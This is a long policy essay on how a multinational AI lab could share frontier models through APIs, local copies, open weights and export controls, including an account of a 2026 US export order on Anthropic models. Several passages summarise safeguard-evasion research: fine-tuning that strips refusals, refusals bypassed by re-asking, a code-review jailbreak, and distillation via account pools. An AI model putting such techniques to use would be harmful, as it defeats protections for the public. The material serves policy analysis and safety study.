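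The treaty's wording lets the state buy whatever is on sale but sets no price, whereas the summary suggests a standing benefit at a favourable price. The project could comply with the treaty while keeping its best model for members and selling outsiders a two-year-old one, or even while putting nothing on sale. Neither version specifies how much computing time a state could buy or how quickly the model would respond, and a slow or tightly rationed service might be of little use to a national health system.

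The draft is unfinished, which may explain the gap, but a state would be giving up its own frontier training in exchange for this access, so its negotiators would read the terms closely. *Import Imperatives*, by the political writer Anton Leicht, argues that a foreign supplier can raise its prices, ration supply when computing power is short, or cut the buyer off, and that standard API terms give little protection because the supplier sets them. Chatham House advises countries that rely on a foreign AI power to seek a formal agreement that guarantees access and sets the conditions for suspending it. In MacAskill's treaty, that might mean a right to buy any model within six months of its first use by members' companies, at the price those companies pay, with a reserved share of computing capacity. The project could still withhold a model it judged too dangerous, but it would have to give that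 as its reason.

The draft lists the ability to buy frontier AI chips among the extra benefits of membership, so a non-member state in good standing couldn't count on having the machines to run a large model at home, even if the project licensed it a copy. It would depend on the API more than a member would.

### Can the lab take it back?

The usual argument for selling API access is that a lab can always withdraw it. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline only days after launching them because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Uren notes that the controls effectively stopped everyone from using the models, not just foreign nationals.

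Cutting off one unwelcome customer is harder. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

A customer that loses access keeps what it has already received. A company keeps the software the model wrote, an intelligence agency keeps the list of security flaws the model found, and engineers still know the methods they learned from it. A student model trained on its answers also keeps working, and if the student's developer publishes the weights, the original model's influence can spread lawfully. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of the American company Thinking Machines, which trained its model Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's openly published Kimi K2.5, although the equivalent use of Claude's answers would have broken Anthropic's terms.

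Customers also come to depend on the service. After the June shutdown, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and customer systems for connections to the two models and consider disabling or rerouting them. Those models had been on sale for only days, whereas after five years the search would take longer and some systems might not work with a substitute. Chatham House warns that this dependence can build unnoticed as a country's data formats and staff training adapt to one supplier.

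Customers' dependence on the API gives the lab power over them but makes that power awkward to use. Closing a foreign hospital's account over its government's behaviour could harm patients, and other customers would notice. Leicht expects that cutting off a whole country would damage a supplier's credibility for a long time. API access is therefore easiest to withdraw in the first weeks, before anyone relies on it. The lab can still stop future use later, but doing so harms both sides more as reliance grows, and it can't undo what the customer has learned.

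### A bank and a defence ministry

Suppose a state outside the joint lab is on decent terms with all the members. A large bank there and the defence ministry both ask for the same model, starting with API access.

A bank that wants to detect fraud, answer customers' letters and repair old software can use the general-sale version. The lab checks who owns the bank, sets a rate limit and watches for signs that someone is reselling the account or harvesting the model's answers. The bank worries about its customers' data passing through a foreign lab and about losing the service, so it asks for a limit on how long the lab keeps logs and for several months' notice of any withdrawal. The lab can agree to most of this, provided it can suspend the account at once in an emergency. The bank would also be wise to keep a second supplier ready.

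The same terms would probably do for the ministry's office work. But the ministry also wants the model to look for weaknesses in military networks, which the ordinary safeguards may block. It would then need a less restricted version, which would be as good at attacking a network as at defending one. The logs are also a problem, because the ministry would knowingly be showing the member governments any secrets it sent to the joint lab. When Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic ended up with surveillance footage from a user probably linked to the Chinese military and with working passwords for a Russian government database. The member governments could also switch off the ministry's tool in a crisis.

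So the ministry asks for a local copy, and the bank, which would like to keep its data at home, does the same.

A copy on sealed machines might be acceptable for the bank. The lab can no longer see what the bank is doing and has to rely on encryption, expiring keys and inspections. It must also worry about burglars and hackers, since a bank is used to guarding money and records but perhaps not a file that a foreign intelligence service badly wants. The contract has some force because a bank has a reputation to lose and assets abroad that a court can seize.

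The ministry's copy would be much harder to control. The ministry would want to run the model on a secret network closed to inspectors and to retrain it on military data, which could strip out the remaining safeguards. If the ministry broke the contract, the lab could refuse it the next model but would have little hope of winning a lawsuit. Members should agree to provide the copy only if they would be content for that state's armed forces to have the model permanently, with no restrictions.

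They would then have to reconsider the bank's request, because the bank's government could legally order it to hand over the machines. Anthropic gives a similar reason for refusing companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate, saying the law can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Encryption would slow the ministry down, perhaps enough to protect the model, but its engineers would have physical access to the machines and no deadline. The lab could serve the bank through an API and still refuse the ministry, but that refusal would be much less effective if the bank had a local copy.

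## Open release of the model's weights

If the lab published its weights, anyone, including the bank and the ministry, could download the model without permission. A lab that sells API access or licences can choose its customers, and a bad choice lets in only one. Open release removes that choice, so member states don't have to agree on a list of approved countries and lab staff don't have to check applications.

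Open release is also permanent. The developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or repair the safeguards, because people can copy the file, share it and run it unseen, as AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A licence changes little. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that Meta can revoke the licence for its Llama models, but revoking a licence doesn't delete existing copies, so people can keep using a model that should not have been released for as long as they find it useful.

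### What happens to the safeguards

A downloaded model retains its training to refuse harmful requests, but it comes without the filters, logs and rate limits that run on the lab's computers. Publishing the weights would be much less risky if that training remained effective on computers the lab doesn't control.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models resist nine kinds of tampering. Six of the methods fine-tune the model on harmful examples, some worded like jailbreaks. Two fine-tune it only on harmless data, to show what an honest user might do by accident, and one leaves the weights unchanged but alters the numbers passing through the network. For each pairing of model and method, a program searched through 40 settings for the most harmful result. A score from 0 to 1 measured how fully, specifically and convincingly the tampered model answered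 harmful requests. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, since a model that answers harmful requests but has lost much of its knowledge isn't much of a threat.

Every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one method. Most were small, but the two larger models in a follow-up test were no more resistant, and 64 harmful examples were enough to raise the score of a Llama model with 70 billion weights to 0.93. Even the harmless data weakened refusals, so a startup could weaken a model's safeguards just by training it to write invoices.

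Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues tested seven, and none withstood a full-strength attack. One defence, TAR, lowered a model's worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on a general test before any attack, compared with 0.45 without the defence. Some defences did better against a deliberately weak attack that used very little harmful data and at most 64 training steps. In one case the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but anyone who has the weights can train for longer than that.

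These scores measure whether the model will answer and how plausible the answer sounds, not whether a recipe would work. Hossain and colleagues also left out a different kind of defence, excluding dangerous material from the training data. If a model never learned much about pathogens, fine-tuning has less to bring back, although an attacker could try to supply the missing texts. This defence looks less promising against cyberattacks, because breaking into software takes much the same knowledge as repairing it.

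Attackers may not need to tamper with an open model to misuse it. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open Chinese model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software. AISI got past the occasional refusals of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by asking again. A joint lab should therefore decide whether to publish a model's weights based on what the model can do without safeguards.

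### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving an open model and several older closed models the same tests, finding the closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two release dates. The research group Epoch AI has done this repeatedly and lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*. Both government institutes have also made estimates, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one of them, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

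| Source | What the tests covered | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Digital Watch (for CAISI) | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | about 4 months |
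| AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it concluded that open models were catching up. Epoch AI's October figure does not show that the gap kept closing after that.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. CAISI's results fit that pattern. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 90%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, they scored 42% and 80%.

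Planners can reasonably assume a lag of half a year behind the frontier, but this is an average over many skills. A model can match the frontier in one skill and be far behind in another.

### The case for publishing

Taxpayers will have paid for the model, and a respectable tradition holds that publicly funded results belong to the public. Article II of CERN's founding Convention requires that the results of its experimental and theoretical work "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". A "CERN for AI" that kept its best work secret would depart from that principle.

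The precedent is weaker than it looks. The same sentence of the Convention says that CERN shall have no concern with work for military requirements. Its founders could promise to publish everything partly because they had ruled out the work that governments would want to hide. A frontier model that can break into computer networks has military uses whether or not anybody intended them. Whether a model is a "result" is also debatable. A lab could publish papers about the model and treat the weights as equipment, like the collider, which nobody expects CERN to give away. But weights, unlike a collider, can be copied for the price of a hard disk, and CERN did give away the software behind the World Wide Web in 1993.

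Outsiders also have a more practical reason to want the weights: independence. AISI notes that users of an open model can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. After Washington restricted foreigners' use of leading American models in June, AFP's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* (2026) reported growing demand for open ones. By August, more than 270 organisations had signed an industry letter against early limits on open weights, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. These users want the permanence that alarms critics, because a member state's next ministers can break a promise of lasting API access to a neighbour but can't take back weights it has already downloaded.

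Publishing the weights also lets more people study the model, and some safety research can't be done without them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it could test the model's cyber skills, handling of biology questions and resistance to hijacking without Z.ai's help. By contrast, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 made before the weights were released, included only a selection of cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

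How useful published weights are depends on what other resources the recipient has. The weights seem to be what economists call a public good, since nobody can be excluded from them and one person's use leaves just as much for others. But Tan and colleagues argue that a frontier model is at best an "impure public good", because it is useless without private resources such as computing power and energy. They compare it to a library whose books are free to all but whose catalogue has grown so large that ordinary readers must hire a guide. They conclude that governments should also pay for the computers and staff that make open models usable.

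If a joint lab published the model's weights, outsiders who already own data centres would benefit most. A health ministry in a poor country might gain more from a subsidised API, or from free time on a public computer with the model already installed, than from a file it can't run. This weakens the claim that publication treats everyone equally, though it isn't an argument for secrecy.

### The case against publishing

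Critics can accept most of this and still oppose publishing a sufficiently capable model. They need to show that it would help some people do serious harm, that those people could afford to run it, that defenders would gain less than attackers, and that attackers couldn't get equal help elsewhere.

The evidence of serious harm is strongest for cyberattacks. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. A 2024 US government review found too little evidence to justify substantial restrictions on open weights. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues), an earlier plan from the think tank behind the CERN blueprint, relied on that review in judging the models of the day probably safe to leave open.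 The review did not rule out restrictions on later models, however, and models have improved greatly since.

The need for private computing power limits attackers much less than it limits what honest users gain from published weights. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the largest open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A national health service that wants the model available day and night for thousands of staff has to spend that much, but an attacker may need the model for only one evening and can rent the machines. AISI estimated the cost of a long run against its simulated company network at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

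Whether defenders gain more is harder to settle. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can then fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the AI safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, and Delangue's example shows only that defenders benefit from a strong model. The joint lab could offer them the same help without arming attackers by giving defenders API access before anyone else. However, defenders in countries the members won't sell to would get nothing.

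Defenders are worse off in biology than in software. A software company can send out a repair overnight, but vaccines take months at best. A model that gave attackers real help with a pathogen would be dangerous to publish even if it were also very useful to doctors.

One reply to the worry about permanence is that models become less dangerous with time. A model that is a dangerous hacking tool this year may be harmless in three years, once companies have repaired the flaws it can find. This is plausible for well-run companies but less so for the many organisations that never update their software, and it doesn't apply to knowledge of how to make a pathogen.

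### If equally capable models are already public

If a rival has already published a model that is just as good at hacking, keeping the joint lab's model closed would deprive honest users and hinder few criminals, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can download the rival's. This is a good argument for release if the rival's model really is as capable, which evaluators can test.

Evaluators would compare the joint lab's model with the best one that people can already download. Both would run without safeguards, and skilled staff would try to get the best performance from each, including by fine-tuning. The tests would be secret and consist of the dangerous tasks themselves. Publication would add little risk if the lab's model completed no attacks that the downloadable model couldn't and was not much cheaper to use. For biology, volunteers could attempt harmless laboratory tasks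 using one model or the other, and the evaluators would compare how far each group got.

A looser comparison can be very misleading, as the case of Kimi K3 shows. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of how well models write the visible parts of websites and apps. A week later the British and American institutes published their results. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, Kimi reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of turning known flaws in browser software into attacks, the best models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi in none. A lab that relied on the website ranking to claim its model was no more dangerous than Kimi could have been badly wrong.

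The same assessment also shows what Kimi's own release added. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model in cyber tests, got only to step 11 on the simulated network. Kimi finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, apparently the first open model to do so. Kimi was well behind the American models, but those were closed and criminals can't download them, so the comparison with GLM-5.2 was the relevant one.

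Developers may also use each other's releases to justify their own. Each can publish a model slightly better than the last open one and call the added risk small, but after ten such releases the total added risk could be large. A joint lab would have to assess its model against a fixed standard of danger as well as against rivals' models.

The argument suits some joint labs much better than others. A European lab such as EFAI will probably start behind the frontier, and if its first models are weaker than the Chinese ones already online, publishing them should add very little risk. Juijn and colleagues suggest that if open models reach the frontier, the lab should build on them and spend its money on safety and applications instead of repeating the training. MacAskill's project is meant to be far ahead of everyone else, and while it was, it could not use the argument to justify releasing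 its best model.

### What multinational bodies have already published

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, sold much of its real-time forecast data under licence for decades. Its Council, where the member states vote, approved a gradual change to open data that began in 2020, and the whole real-time catalogue has been under an open licence since October 2025. Users who want large volumes delivered quickly still pay for that service. ECMWF has also published the weights of AIFS, an AI forecasting model that went into daily operation in February 2025 alongside its older physics-based system.

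It makes sense that the Council made the decision on data, since member governments would have to cover any lost income. Staff can then publish each day's forecasts without consulting the Council again. The division between free data and paid delivery is also close to the one Tan and colleagues' argument suggests for AI, where a joint lab could give the weights away and charge for running them.

Some language models are also of this kind. Chile's national AI centre coordinates Latam-GPT, an open model that institutions across Latin America are building to handle the region's languages and culture better than American products do. An international group of researchers built BLOOM, an earlier multilingual model with 176 billion weights. Tan and colleagues write that the group trained it on a French public supercomputer with support from France's national research centre.

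Releasing the weights of a frontier model would be a harder decision than any of these cases. AIFS only forecasts the weather, and fine-tuning will not make it useful for hacking. Latam-GPT and BLOOM are general-purpose, but stronger models were available elsewhere, so criminals had little reason to choose them. A frontier model would be general-purpose and, for at least some months, better than any other available model. It would also cost far more to build, and the members would be giving away something they could have sold for a great deal of money.

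Publishing the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the model. Tan and colleagues counted about 6 million monthly downloads for one of Meta's small Llama models in May 2025, compared with 29,000 for a comparable model from the non-profit OLMo project. A joint lab that hoped to serve the public by publishing its weights would also need to pay for hosting, support and updates.

### Openness as foreign policy

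Governments also publish models, or let their companies do so, to win support from other countries. On 17 June 2026 China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) compares this with the G7 summit then ending in France, where leaders had discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models. Developing countries could hardly miss that China was offering cheap or free models to all while the G7 was debating whom to trust.

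In July China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness and sharing in AI. Webster thinks the many observers who took this as an endorsement of open weights read too much into it. In the same speech Xi asked for AI to be secure and controllable, and he ended with a warning about loss of control. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness and control, and that a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could change its policy. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change it, because the state already watches its internet so closely.

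China gains a lot from releasing models openly. Webster mentions goodwill, business for Chinese cloud companies and pressure on the high prices of American ones. Open release also suits companies that are short of chips, because other people's computers serve the users.

For a joint lab, this weakens the case for refusing outsiders all access. A government that the lab turned away could download a Chinese model the same day, and its engineers would then learn Chinese tools and perhaps buy Chinese computing time. The members would lose influence and gain little security. But the lab can compete for influence without publishing its best model. Many governments might prefer a reliable, fairly priced service backed by a treaty to model weights they lack the computers to run. The lab would have to convince them that it won't cut them off, which is harder after the events of June.

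### Publishing later, smaller or less

The lab has options between publishing its newest model and publishing nothing. Juijn and colleagues propose two levels of security, with most research in an open lower tier and any model that crosses a set danger threshold in a closed upper tier. Under this kind of scheme, the lab could publish models after a delay, publish weaker ones, or publish its methods and keep the weights private.

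A delay gives defenders time. AISI describes the lag of open models as a preparation period, in which people with access to the best closed systems can find and repair flaws before similar abilities spread. A joint lab could create such a period on purpose by giving defenders the closed model for six months and then publishing it. CERN does something similar with data from its main experiments, which it starts to release about five years after collection. (A five-year-old AI model would mostly interest historians.)

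A fixed release date lets outsiders plan, but the model might still be dangerous when the date arrives. It would be safer to wait until the best downloadable model matches the lab's own on dangerous tasks, though outsiders then couldn't know when, or whether, they would get the weights. The lab could set a date and let the member states vote to postpone it if tests showed the model was still dangerous. If the model helped with biological weapons, the members should expect to keep postponing.

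Weaker models are easier to release openly. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5, which it kept closed. The open model scored about 141 on Epoch AI's index of general ability and GPT-5 scored about 150, so outsiders got a useful model while OpenAI kept its lead. A joint lab could likewise release a weaker model with each generation, though it shouldn't assume that a small model is a weak one. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. A small model distilled from a large one may also have picked up some of its dangerous skills, so each small model needs its own tests before release.

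Publishing methods without weights comes closest to what CERN does. The lab would describe how it trained the model, what it measured and what went wrong. This would help academics, but it would not directly help a startup that wanted a free model. A more efficient way to train a frontier model is most useful to the few organisations with enough chips to use it, and some of those will be the lab's competitors. In MacAskill's design, where the lead is meant to give time for caution, a paper describing such a method could do more damage than releasing an old set of weights, and it would be just as impossible to recall. The case for publishing methods for testing models or detecting deception is stronger, because the members gain if their rivals adopt them. Somebody in the lab would have to separate the two kinds of paper before publication, and researchers who have built their careers on publishing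 are unlikely to welcome that.

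## National export controls over a shared model

A member state's export controls can block access that the members have jointly approved. An export control is a national law that requires permission before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners, and a vote by a joint lab's governing body doesn't override it. Suppose the members decide to give a Brazilian university API access, but the government hosting the lab's computers bans the sale. The lab's director must then break either the founding agreement or the host country's criminal law, and will presumably obey the host government because its police can enforce the law on site.

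In June 2026, the United States barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No joint lab has faced such a ban. American law would also matter to a joint lab in Europe or Asia, because it can apply to American technology abroad, and most developers of frontier models use chips that depend on that technology.

### Exports that never leave the building

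The American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover several kinds of transaction, including some that take place entirely outside the United States. Suppose a joint lab in Virginia has trained a model whose weights the regulations control. Sending a copy to a data centre in Munich is an export. If the Munich centre sends the copy on to Warsaw, that is a re-export, and it needs American permission. A handover between two companies in Munich is an in-country transfer, which the regulations can also restrict.

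Under the US deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. US citizens and lawful permanent residents aren't foreign for this purpose. If a Japanese engineer at the Virginia lab opens the file of weights, US law can treat that as an export to Japan. A joint lab in the United States would employ scientists from all its member states, so it might make an export each time a new foreign colleague logged in.

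Weights fit these rules fairly well. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself. API access is much harder to fit because the weights and source code don't move. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and kept to that view for years. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), companies could let foreigners use software on an American server as long as the users couldn't download it and received no code, software key or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreigners' remote use of controlled technology under export control, but the bill had not become law by June.

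A government could still argue that selling a model's answers releases the technology, because a rival with enough of them can distill the model. Harvard Law Review finds this hard to reconcile with the treatment of ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make a finished program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answers one.

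Rozenshtein makes a better argument, which is that an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself qualify as technology, since the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. The user certainly receives that answer. But this argument would only justify blocking particular answers. To ban all foreign use on this ground, a government would have to show that the lab's filters can't reliably block the dangerous ones, which is more a factual dispute than a legal one.

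### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had already extended Mythos access to fifteen partner countries when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, it received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, until further notice, to apply for an individual export licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and made no exception for the partner countries.

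Anthropic doesn't collect its users' nationality, as the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out, so it could not block only foreign users. It switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, within hours. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company in confidence that a particular kind of transaction now needs an export licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation normally held for a new regulation. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on goods and technology at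 risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground was an odd basis for a ban that included Canadians. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using that ground against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, or for treating remote use of a model as an export. The decision also involved very few people. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a congressional committee that other government departments had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

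The G7 discussed access for "trusted partners" in Évian, France, while the models were switched off. Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were both due to attend. The other six G7 governments were negotiating future access to American AI in the same week that the US government had barred all their citizens from its newest models.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick called the listed organisations "trusted partners". They were American, and Anthropic described them as operating and defending critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that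 the loss of the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. The second letter did not restore those allies' access, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, also to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI was not under an order. It had shown the government what the model could do and limited the launch at the government's request, calling this a short-term step. A joint lab should expect such requests too, and the other members would find them harder to contest than a formal ban because there would be no legal document to challenge.

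Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The models became available again after 18 days, a week after the lawsuit began, which left a court very little time to decide whether the order had been legal.

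### Was the order justified?

The government's case began when a company that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export control only after it refused. In his letter, Lutnick gave the reason for the control as a fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

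Speed matters because nobody can take back what a customer has learned from a model. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the order as the cautious choice, with officials stopping the possible export first and settling the technical argument afterwards. Anthropic had itself warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and kept it from wide release. That July, AISI then tested Mythos 5 with the cyber filters off. The tests showed how much damage the model could attempt, but not how easily a customer could get past Fable's filters.

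Anthropic thought the evidence was thin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it reported that officials had described the problem to it only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration, this found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same kind of flaw without any special technique, and defenders use them for this every day.

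Anthropic also disputed the standard, arguing that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. Before the launch, its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and nobody had found a jailbreak that opened up a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic had never promised perfect resistance, which it suspects no developer can achieve. It relied on making jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop and on catching them quickly, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to help catch them. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5 for release, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

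These accounts are partly compatible. The demonstration found minor flaws, but a skilled attacker might do more harm with the same trick, so officials had some reason to worry. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same work for anybody who asked, the ban protected very little. Anthropic also had some grounds to suspect the government's motives, since the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. However, the limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence that the order wasn't simply a vendetta.

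The weakest part of the order was its focus on nationality. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, and an order about a dangerous fault would have covered both. The government seems to have used a law about foreigners because it had no law for recalling an unsafe model. Anthropic says it would accept a power to block unsafe releases if a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Members of a joint lab would need such a process even more, because otherwise one member's minister could cut off the others' access without showing them the evidence.

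### What became of the control on weights

The United States had written a much more careful control 17 months earlier. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled technology, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. BIS used the amount of computation used in training as a rough measure of ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

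The rule did not control published weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one, because a spy would have no reason to steal a model worse than one available for free. It placed no new restrictions on API access. BIS explained that controlling where the weights were stored would let people across the world keep using even the most advanced models. The June order, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control.

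The rule required a licence to export closed weights above the threshold to any destination, but companies headquartered in eighteen favoured places could receive them without one if they met security conditions. These places included Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the UK and ten EU countries. BIS would normally refuse applications for anywhere else, reasoning that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model.

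BIS also allowed employees of any nationality to work with the weights without needing permission for a deemed export, provided their employer had its headquarters in the United States or a favoured country. This would have covered a Brazilian engineer at a London lab, whereas the June order would have shut out that engineer and all their British colleagues.

Companies never had to follow the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* noted that the rule was still formally part of the regulations in mid-2026, although many people spoke of it as gone. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still contained an entry for model weights that BIS had said it would not enforce, and that entry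 would not have applied to ordinary API users anyway.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the regulations implementing the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about chips. BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, according to the new rule's summary in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The rescission also removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which lists no replacement.

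A lab would be unwise after June to assume that the deletion lets it send closed weights abroad freely, because the "is informed" letter doesn't depend on an entry in the list. The deletion also removed the published threshold and the favoured countries, which developers could at least use to work out whether they needed a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category in the control list to publish the technical features that worry it. A joint lab could then find out before training whether its model would need an export licence.

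### Four tests of who is foreign

Any control on access has to separate insiders from foreigners, and the American measures did so in different ways. A government can consider a user's nationality, where the user is, who owns the user's company, or how friendly the user's government is. The table shows how these approaches differ in two hard cases, with France as a member state of the joint lab and India and China as outsiders.

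| Test | Indian researcher employed by the joint lab in France | French subsidiary of a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality or place of incorporation | Refused | Accepted |
| Location | Accepted | Accepted |
| Ownership of the company | Accepted, through the employer | Refused |
| Alignment of the state | Depends on India's standing | Depends on whether France or China counts |

The June order used nationality as its test. The American definition of a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated, so a Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary would count as American and a British hospital would count as foreign. For individuals, the test applies to many of the lab's own staff. Rozenshtein warns that a control on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that alarmed the government.

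Customers would have the same trouble with their staff. Greenberg Traurig advised companies that they might also have to control indirect use, such as when a foreign employee uses a sales tool that sends requests to the model. A joint lab could collect nationality data, which would have let Anthropic keep Fable running for Americans. But a single member could then order the lab to cut off one nationality without disrupting access for its own citizens, which would remove some of the pressure on its government to relent.

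Location is easier to check, at least roughly, from a user's internet address, but it is also easy to fake, as the relays behind the distillation campaigns showed. Location checks work better for equipment than for people, because inspectors can visit a data centre.

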